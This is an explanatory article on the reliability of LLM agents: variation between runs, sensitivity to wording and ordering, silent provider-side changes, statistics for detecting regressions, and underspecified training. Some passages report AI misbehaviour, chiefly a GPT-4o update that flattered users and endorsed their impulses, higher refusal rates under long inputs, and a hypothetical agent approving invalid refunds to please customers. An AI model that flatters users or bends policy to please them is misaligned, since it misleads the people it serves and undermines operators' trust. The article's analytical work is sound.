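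For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. Two imaginary agents with the same average help to interpret these numbers:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 34.4% of tasks | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, as measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Has an independent 34.4% chance on every attempt at every task | 34.4% | 88% | 0.5% |

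The real agent falls between them. In five attempts at each task, it solved 15.5% of tasks every time, 37.4% some of the time and 47.1% never. Two runs therefore gave different outcomes on 15% to 22% of tasks, on average. Most of this variation doesn't show in the total score, because the tasks that only one run solves are largely offset by tasks that only the other solves. An operator who sees a score of 34% one day and 35% the next could easily conclude that the agent behaved almost identically both times.

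A programmer who can test five proposed fixes and keep one that works cares about pass@5. The refund shop cares more about pass^5, because every customer with the same valid claim should get the refund.

### When the tools never change

Some of the variation in these experiments could have come from the tools. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ruled this out by building ten simulated tools, such as a calendar and an email search, that always returned the same output for the same input. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each attempted 19 short office tasks ten times at temperature 1.0, 1,140 runs in total.

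Yagubyan compared two runs' sequences of tool calls by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. If one run looks up an order, confirms the customer's identity and pays, and another skips the identity check, the sequences differ by one insertion. Dividing that one change by three, the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.67. A separate measure compares the details, or arguments, that the model supplies with each call. It divides the number of details that two calls share by the number of distinct details across both calls. If two refund calls have the same order number and amount but different notes, they share two of four distinct details and score 0.5.

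The agents mostly used the same sequence of tools but varied more in the details, with average similarities of 0.87 and 0.69 respectively across all models and tasks. Their final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time. The tools were deterministic, so all of this variation came from running the models.

Agents varied more when requests were vague. On tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the consistency score for details was 0.52, against 0.72 on clearly specified tasks. Yagubyan concludes that writing clearer tasks does more for consistency than changing the model. This fits the data for details, where the differences between models were not statistically significant. But the choice of model did affect how consistent the order of tools was. Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 0.71 on this measure, while the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92.

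When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan recommends monitoring those steps, but the tasks typically needed only two or three calls, so most differences had to appear early. For an agent that makes a hundred calls, the first two may be much less informative.

Agents that repeated their tool sequences also tended to complete tasks correctly. Yagubyan divided the combinations of model and task at a sequence similarity of 0.90. Those above it succeeded 90.2% of the time, and those below it 61.2%. Variation in details had no significant relation to success, and Yagubyan calls it benign. But much of that variation was in search terms and message wording, and the scoring accepted any details that matched an expected pattern. The finding therefore doesn't show that such variation would be harmless for the refund shop, where a difference in one detail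 could mean a refund of $800 instead of $80.

### Whether better models are more consistent

In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best combination was also more consistent than the weaker one in the table above. Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt, 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and 49.1% in all five. It therefore solved 27.1% of tasks in some attempts but not others, compared with 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview. But this consistency depends partly on the scaffold. In R2E-Gym at temperature zero, allowing five attempts raised Devstral-2's success rate by 24.9 points, the largest gain of any combination.

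Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA, running each task five times. They used only 26 of the airline tasks in τ-bench because the other 24 contained errors. They also used 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

Their measure of outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. Suppose the refund agent handles one case correctly in all five runs, another in four and a third in two. The values of p are 1, 0.8 and 0.4, the squares are 1, 0.36 and 0.04, and the average is 0.47. A task that fails in all five runs also scores 1, because the measure concerns repetition, not success. An agent with an even chance of succeeding on each run would score about 0.2 on average, not zero, because five random results are sometimes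 lopsided by chance. The formula in an earlier preprint contained an error, so the published version is the one to use.

Outcome consistency was low across the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. However, on the paper's combined measure, models that reason before they answer were generally more reliable than those that do not.

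An agent that almost never fails must be fairly consistent, though. If an agent succeeds on a share a of all runs, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.04 for a success rate of 60%, 0.64 for 90% and 0.96 for 99%. At lower success rates, an agent can improve and still be very inconsistent, and the measurements indicate that current models show much of the inconsistency this limit allows.

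The agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Rabanser and colleagues compared how often each type of action occurred in two runs, and separately compared the full sequences. An agent might take the same actions in both runs but confirm the customer's identity before looking up their purchase in one and after it in the other. Some gap is built into the comparison, because matching sequences requires matching the actions as well as their order. The order of actions still matters to an operator whose policy requires an identity check before any payment. The amount of work also varied, particularly on GAIA, where most models' use of computing resources became less predictable on harder tasks.

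The comparison between models has limits. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, and Devstral-2's scores show how much a scaffold can affect results. The reasoning models kept their default temperature, so they may have sampled at random while the others did not. The agents on GAIA browsed the web and may have read different pages in different runs. The finding that consistency has improved little therefore applies to these complete agents, and not necessarily to the models alone.

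### Consistent mistakes and random ones

A success rate of 60% can mean that an agent makes the same mistakes every time, or that it fails unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these possibilities with a standard statistical tool, the bias-variance decomposition. Suppose an agent attempts a task R times, with y_r = 1 if run r passes the test and 0 if it fails, and let ȳ be the share of runs that pass. Then

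(1/R) Σ_r (1 − y_r)² = (1 − ȳ)² + (1/R) Σ_r (y_r − ȳ)²

The left side is the error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the average result is from a pass. The second is the variance, which measures how much individual runs vary around that average. An agent that passes 60% of the time has an error of 0.40, which is the sum of a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24.

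Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, here 0.24/0.40 = 0.6. For a set of tasks, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. A value of 0 means the agent makes the same errors on every run, and a value of 1 means all its errors come from inconsistency.

For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a high value does not mean that the agent is bad. If an agent's pass rate improves from 60% to 90%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, even though it fails only a quarter as often.

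Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, the coding problems of SWE-bench Verified, and questions about AI safety. The researchers collected about 30 answers per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples placed before the question, so some of the measured variance came from changes in the input. They analysed these questions with a version of the decomposition designed for probabilities, and alternative versions gave similar results.

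Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in all these settings where it could be measured. Because questions that lead to long reasoning are also harder, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, separating those longer than the median from those shorter. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer runs, so the difficulty of the question cannot explain the difference. It remains unclear whether length causes the inconsistency, since a model that has gone wrong may produce more text. The paper does not investigate the mechanism.

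The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so the total error shrank but a larger share of it came from inconsistency. These networks had at most 5 million weights and performed a single artificial task, so they are only a loose analogy for an agent.

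### The dispute over what this implies

Based on these measurements, Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

This drew several published criticisms. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the paper defines "incoherence" narrowly but then relies on its everyday meaning, which is acting without a clear purpose. Under the paper's definition, an agent that books the right flight 99 times and the wrong one once has an error-incoherence of 0.99. RobertM also argues that the experiments could not justify conclusions about future alignment, whatever their results.

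*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the hot mess paper's results cannot establish its conclusion about the models tested, because they also fit a plausible hypothesis that has nothing to do with those models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the measurements but argues that a single ratio combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

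A critic asked whether a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 should reassure anyone, given its huge error-incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that this would be a much better position to be in, and that simple measures and their trends are better guides to future systems than thought experiments. But it would be better because of the tiny bias, not the high error-incoherence. Multiplying both the variance and the squared bias by a hundred would make the total error a hundred times larger without changing the error-incoherence.

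The critics have the stronger case on the forecast. The benchmark tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues say they do not believe the models' training goals were seriously wrong for these tasks. They add that where developers specify a goal badly, the resulting bias could account for most of the error as models improve. For example, an agent trained to please customers might consistently approve invalid refunds. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often developers will train agents towards a wrong goal.

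Most of these objections do not undermine the narrower finding that errors become less consistent in longer runs. Operators can use it to judge what kind of failure to expect, which matters because repeated runs can correct random errors but not consistent ones.

### Making use of variation

Variation between runs can be an advantage. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of its tasks on one attempt but 52.9% at least once in five. An agent that behaved identically on every run would have gained nothing from the extra attempts. To benefit, the operator must be able to recognise a successful attempt, which programmers can do by running tests on each proposed change. If the tests are poor or there are none, the five-attempt figure overstates what an operator can achieve.

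Without a reliable check, the operator can combine the answers from several runs. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged the model's probabilities for the options across groups of up to 32 answers. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. In the earlier example, with a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24, averaging four independent runs would reduce the variance to 0.06 and the error from 0.40 to 0.22. Averaging more runs would reduce the error further, but not below the squared bias of 0.16.

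Voting has a similar limit. Taking the majority answer from five independent runs helps when each run is right 60% of the time, but on a case where each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer to 32%. It makes the agent's answers more consistent in both cases, even though it makes them less accurate in the second.

Repeated attempts are also harder when an agent's actions are difficult to undo. A coding agent can start again from a fresh copy of the program, but a shop cannot send a customer five refunds and then keep the best one. The shop can instead run its agent five times with permission to read the order but not to pay, and compare the recommendations before sending any money.

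## Changes in wording, context and the served model

Running the same request several times shows how much an agent's behaviour varies when its input and model stay the same. In everyday use both change, and the agent may behave differently because of a change that the shop did not notice or could not see.

### The same meaning in different words

"I would like to return order 12345" and "refund pls, 12345" are different inputs to a model, and its design does not guarantee that they produce the same scores. Training on many phrasings of the same request makes the model's outputs similar for similar meanings, but not identical. Suppose the score for approval is 0.4 above the score for refusal with the first message, and 0.1 below it with the second. At a temperature of 1, the chance of approval drops from 60% to 47.5%. At a temperature of zero, the agent always approves the first request and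 refuses the second.

Even the layout of a request can affect a model's accuracy. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied only separators, capital letters and spacing, as in "Order: 12345" and "ORDER - 12345", and measured how much accuracy changed. According to *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), they found large differences and argued that researchers should report results for several plausible formats. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a later test in which Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, scored 9% with its worst prompt and 55% with its best.

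Some of this apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each set. One common way to score multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and ignores its reply. Scored this way, Google's Gemma 2 got between 25% and 90% of one set of science questions right, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second language model judged the replies instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

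Hua and colleagues conclude that current models are more robust than researchers had believed. That seems right for average scores, but less so for single questions. Human annotators checked the replies to 300 questions, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. Annotators' mistakes and rounding may explain some of the changes in verdict. As with the coding agents, these changes largely cancel out in the average, but they can still affect a customer who writes one message and gets one decision.

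Other recent tests also found that rewording had little effect on average results. In *ManagerBench* (2025), rewording the goal changed the scores of four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, by at most about five points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts with paraphrases that had passed a check for equal meaning, and found no statistically reliable shift in any of four models.

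There is less evidence on how wording affects agents, because researchers have mostly studied it in single exchanges, as *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested whether 21 models, nearly all of them small open-weight ones, called the right tool. Typos and paraphrases lowered every model's score by less than five points on average, but each test case needed only one turn. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, gave agents multi-step tasks such as booking travel and processing returns. Success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the requests were reworded and contained irrelevant details and corrections, as real customers' messages do. That test had only 20 tasks and used models from 2024 and early 2025.

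Wording seems to matter most when a request leaves the choice open. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes agents that received files and tools but no definite task. In one scenario, a Qwen model given the original prompt stated in 60% of runs that it needed an instruction. It did so in no runs with one rewording and in every run with another. Each wording had only ten runs, but a difference between none and all ten is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

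Clearer instructions help agents succeed more consistently. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success, using details from the test's scoring program, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5. Customers rarely supply such details, but the shop can put them in its policy, for example by stating whether the 30 days include the day of delivery.

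### Order, names and length

The text that reaches the model also contains tool descriptions, search results and records, and their arrangement can affect a decision. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that searched for evidence and saw the same documents on the first page of results in different orders. In nine of ten models, swapping the positions of a document that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer changed how often the agents adopted an answer by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the test detected an effect in only one. An agent that searches can stop reading early, so the first result may also determine what else it sees.

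Whether order favours the first or second option depends on the model. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models from OpenAI and DeepSeek chose the first of two tools with equally neutral descriptions in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude chose it in only 21%. Order mattered most when the descriptions gave no reason to prefer either tool. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) reports a similar test in which models chose between two possible improvements to a product or other object. Swapping the two options reversed 18.8% of GPT-5.6-Terra's clear preferences and 46.2% of Claude Sonnet 5's. An operator that switches models can therefore get different choices from an unchanged list.

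In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, misleading tool names and descriptions lowered accuracy by about 40 points, a much larger effect than typos had. A typical error was to choose a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description listed a higher cost. Larger models were not reliably better at avoiding such errors. If the shop's programmers add a second refund tool called "refund_fast", they may change the agent's behaviour more than customers' typos do.

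Visual changes that a person would barely notice can also affect how reliably an agent completes tasks on a computer. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%. GPT-5's share fell by four percentage points, which could be chance, and Kimi 2.5's did not change.

Input length alone can affect how a model behaves. In tests reported in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), two small open-weight models did worse as researchers added only blank space to the input. Closed models generally held up better, and a few scores rose. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), some agents performed much worse by 100,000 tokens, although their developers advertised context windows of a million or more. Padding also changed how often agents refused requests,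 and one model's refusal rate rose to nearly 40%. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), four leading models gave up, or gave uncertain wrong answers, long before they filled their context windows.

Deleting older text can make an agent's performance worse. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents that kept their normal text with agents whose text was shortened or padded. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by 0.64 with normal text, 0.67 with padding and 0.50 with shortened text. The paper attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps, not to the length of the text. But the padded agents did worse than the normal ones at every number of steps, so the extra text still hurt performance. An operator can probably remove irrelevant text from the refund agent's context safely, as long as the agent keeps its record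 of what it has already checked.

### When the provider changes the service

A model's name does not fully identify the system behind it. The provider can change the weights without changing the name, as OpenAI did with five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. It can also rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) or change the reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much intermediate text the model writes before it answers). Some services choose between several models for each request. Providers also retire old versions, which forces customers to switch to another model.

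OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and two accounts from Anthropic show how such changes reach users and how long they can last. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in Anthropic's servers, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes in 2026 to the coding agent Claude Code and related products.

| Change | Began | Effect | Time until fix or reversal |
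|---|---|---|---|
| New version of GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | Flattery, and approval of users' doubts, anger and impulses | Rollback began after 4 days and took about another day |
| Requests sent to the wrong Claude servers | 5 August 2025 | Worse replies from Sonnet 4 | 30 days until the first fix |
| Faulty setting on some of Anthropic's chips | 25 August 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and errors in code | 8 days |
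| New code for picking tokens | 25–26 August 2025 | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, longer for Opus 3 |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | Users found the agent less intelligent | 34 days |
| Faulty deletion of earlier reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | 15 days |
| Instruction to write less in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | Worse code | 4 days |

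OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in the company's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and released the update. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April, three days after the rollout began, OpenAI could see the problem.

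Users complained from early August 2025, but Anthropic began investigating only late that month. At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message misrouted, and their later messages were likely to go to the same servers. The token-selection fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

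The problems in 2026 came from Anthropic's changes to the scaffold and its settings, not from the weights, and customers who called the model directly through its API saw no effect. The fault in deleting old reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. It passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The instruction to write less also passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Users helped to find the problems. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first, although Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report.

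In both years, Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. An operator faces the same difficulty with less data.

### How many runs it takes to see a change

Suppose the refund agent used to succeed in 90% of test runs, and the shop wants to know whether an update has lowered this to 85%. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two success rates. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the number of runs needed on each side is

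n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 682

So the shop needs about 680 runs before the update and 680 after. With only 100 before and 100 after, it would detect the fall about one time in five. Even if the agent had not changed, its score would drop by five points or more about one time in seven.

This calculation assumes a new, randomly chosen case for every run. Using the same cases before and after the update takes fewer runs. Suppose 80% of the cases always succeed, and the rest succeed half the time before the update and a quarter of the time after it. The averages are again 90% and 85%, but luck affects only a fifth of the cases. The two terms in the bracket shrink to 0.05 and 0.0375, so about 275 runs before the update and 275 after it are enough. The shop could run 55 cases five times each, before and after. It would then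 learn whether the agent has changed on those 55 cases, which may not represent its other customers.

This kind of test is impractical for detecting faults that affect few requests. Even if every request in Anthropic's misrouted 0.8% had failed, a success rate of 90% would have fallen only to 89.3%, and detecting that drop takes about 28,000 runs on each side of the comparison. A change can also end before the test does. A shop that runs 100 new cases a night needs a week to collect 680, but after four days Anthropic withdrew its instruction to write less.

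The total score alone is not enough either. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable total score between runs of any model, but its results on individual tasks varied most. The shop should therefore compare its results case by case. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test, which compares b, the number of tasks that the agent solves in every run only after the change, with c, the number that it solved in every run only before. If (b − c)² / (b + c) exceeds 3.84, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With 6 gains and 18 losses, the result is 144/24 = 6, which points to a real decline. With 18 of each, the result is zero, although 36 cases have changed. To judge whether 36 is unusual, the shop can test the old version twice and count how many cases change without any update.

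### What an operator can hold fixed

Where a provider offers dated versions of a model, an operator can pin one by requesting it by name instead of accepting the newest. Pinning protects the shop from an unannounced change of weights like OpenAI's, but it would not have prevented Anthropic's faults of 2025, which were in the servers. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent repeated prompts to a dated version of GPT-4o mini at temperature zero. The number of different answers averaged 24% of the number of runs, or about 7 in 30, and rose to 57% when the wording of the prompts varied. The measure counts even trivial differences in phrasing, but the results show that a pinned version can still give different replies to the same prompt.

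Operators also need to pin the scaffold and settings. An operator that writes its own scaffold and states the reasoning effort in each request would have avoided all three changes of 2026. Most Claude Code users kept the lower default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. A pin lasts only until the provider retires the version. The shop should compare the old and new versions before then, because it can't run the old one afterwards.

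For such comparisons the shop needs a regression set, a fixed collection of cases with known correct outcomes. Scoring should check whether the right amount reached the right customer and ignore the phrasing of the reply, since rigid scoring can produce false alarms. The set should include each case in several wordings, to measure what Rabanser and colleagues call prompt robustness, and with the records in different orders. Gupta's tests similarly require two descriptions of the same task to produce the same final database state. But a regression set only covers the behaviour that somebody thought to include. OpenAI ran many tests before its April update, but none for sycophancy. The shop should therefore keep watching live refunds and complaints, and add a case whenever they expose a new kind of mistake.

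Repeating tests before and after a change helps only if the shop knows when the change happened. To catch unannounced changes, the shop has to test on a schedule. It can still miss a fault that comes and goes with the provider's load, because the fault may occur only between tests.

Hosting an open-weight model gives an operator the most control, because the weights, server software and chips then change only when the operator changes them. It also makes the operator responsible for finding faults like those Anthropic's engineers took weeks to trace. Even on a self-hosted model, answers can still vary with the wording of the input. Nicholson also ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on a single chip, one request at a time and with fixed seeds, and varying the wording still raised the number of different answers from 9% to 27% of the number of runs.

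## Why the same training can produce different models

Sampling, rounding, wording and server changes affect a model that has already been trained. Variation also arises during training. If a developer trained a model twice on the same data with the same code, the two models would usually get similar test scores but answer some requests differently.

### Many sets of weights fit the same examples

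Training begins with random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the training text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.3. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

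θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss on the batch, ∇L is the list of its slopes with respect to the weights, and η sets the size of the step.

Many different sets of weights have a low loss. Some of them produce the same outputs for every input. For example, swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections changes the weights but not the output. Other sets produce the same outputs on the training examples but different outputs on other inputs.

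The earlier case, in which only the punctual customers were polite, can be reduced to a refund model with two weights. It approves a request if the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. The input x₁ is 1 for a request within the 30 days and −1 for a late one, and x₂ is 1 for a polite customer and −1 for a rude one. The training data contain only the first two cases below:

| Request | x₁ | x₂ | Correct score | Date rule (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0) | Tone rule (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1) |
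|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, day 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rude, day 45 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rude, day 10 (new) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With squared error, the loss on both training cases is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The slope is the same for both weights, so every training step adds the same amount to each, and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. That difference is the score of the rude customer on day 10, so the random starting weights alone determine the result in this new case. A model that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3) and approves the refund, while one that starts at (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7) and refuses it.

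### What selects one solution

In this small model, the order of the examples makes no difference, because both push the weights along the same line. In a network with many layers, the effect of an example depends on the weights at that moment, so the order of the data also affects the final weights. A random seed usually determines both the initial weights and the order. Dodge and colleagues (2020), cited in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), found that initial weights and data order contribute equally to variation in performance.

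Rounding differences in hardware arithmetic, which can alter a reply, can also alter a training step. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier work showing that training runs can diverge even with every seed fixed. The effect on scores can be small. *LODESTAR* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Repeating its training with the same seed moved its average score from 0.5343 to 0.5333, although answer sampling and the placement of work on the chips also varied. Changing the order of the training questions gave a standard deviation of 0.0054.

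Careful engineering and a fixed seed can make training repeatable. In *GzDRL* (2026), five training runs of a simulated hovering robot with the same seed produced identical weights at every saved checkpoint. Five runs with different seeds had no checkpoint in common, and their final results varied by 7%. Fixing the seed does not make the resulting model a better choice than one trained with another seed.

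The training method also favours some solutions over others. When the two-weight model starts at (0, 0), it ends at (0.5, 0.5), which is the perfect fit with the smallest weights. This solution gives the rude customer on day 10 a score of exactly zero. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) analyses a larger mathematical model with the same tendency towards small weights. For each trained version, a small shift in the inputs can roughly triple its error but hardly affect a version trained with other random features. So this tendency narrows the choice of solutions without ensuring that the chosen one works on new inputs.

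### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the developer kept out of training. If f is a model, ℓ its error on one case and P the source of the data, the developer checks only the average error

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

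All models for which this value is close to the minimum look the same to the developer, but they can behave very differently on data from another source.

Underspecification differs from a fault caused by the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks did help predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a retrained model would probably rely on them too. An underspecified pipeline can produce a different fault with each training run, and some runs may produce no serious fault.

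Models fitted to the same data can make different predictions even when the underlying theory is correct, as epidemic forecasting shows. In a standard model, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.2 a day, and the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak. With β = 1.2 and D = 1, the rate is also 0.2, but the predicted peak is 1.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

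Researchers looked for underspecification in practical systems by training the same model several times, changing only an arbitrary detail such as the random seed. They checked that the copies scored nearly the same on held-out data, then ran stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a way that matters in practice. A wider spread between the copies' scores on a stress test shows that training left this part of their behaviour open, whereas an equal drop for every copy would only show that the test was harder.

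In vision, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from one shared starting point. The table gives the average percentage of images that the copies classified correctly, with the standard deviation:

| Images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
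| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |

The ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly one pair of copies in seven would differ by five points or more. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on distorted ones. The larger BiT model was more accurate throughout, but its copies still varied far more on some distorted images than on ordinary ones.

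The medical test used ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random weights added for fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more between copies on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images of the standard test. If the smaller number of images were the only cause, the probability of so large a difference in spread would be 0.7%. Two of the copies differed little in how their confidence related to actual disease on the four familiar cameras, but they differed clearly on the new camera. A hospital that bought the new camera could not have used the standard test to tell which copy to choose.

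A similar experiment on skin conditions was less conclusive. The ten copies appeared to vary more on some skin types than overall, but chance could explain the extra variation for all but one skin type, which had 798 images. D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

### Repeated training of language models

McCoy, Min and Linzen had already found this pattern in Google's language model BERT in 2019. Their paper, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, reports that copies of BERT with similar test scores generalised very differently. D'Amour and colleagues replicated the result and showed that the seed used in pre-training, the first, general stage of training, matters as well as the seed used in fine-tuning.

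They also pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on the task of identifying whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how strongly each copy linked professions to women, and the correlation with the share of women in those professions in the United States ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Two copies with the same accuracy could therefore rely on gender to quite different degrees.

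Language models now train on far more tokens than they have weights, so the data might determine more of what a model learns. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) examined this with ten pre-training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, all using the same collection of 300 billion tokens. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, and they conclude that training is largely stable.

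Individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. With four options and 25% agreement by chance, this means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates the extreme case with two fine-tuned models that both score 60% but overlap on only 20% of predictions. This is the smallest overlap possible, because two models that each score 60% must both be right on at least 20% of cases.

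Two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in the loss and worse final accuracy. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. But the researchers needed 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably, so a developer could not have stopped a bad run early enough to save much computation.

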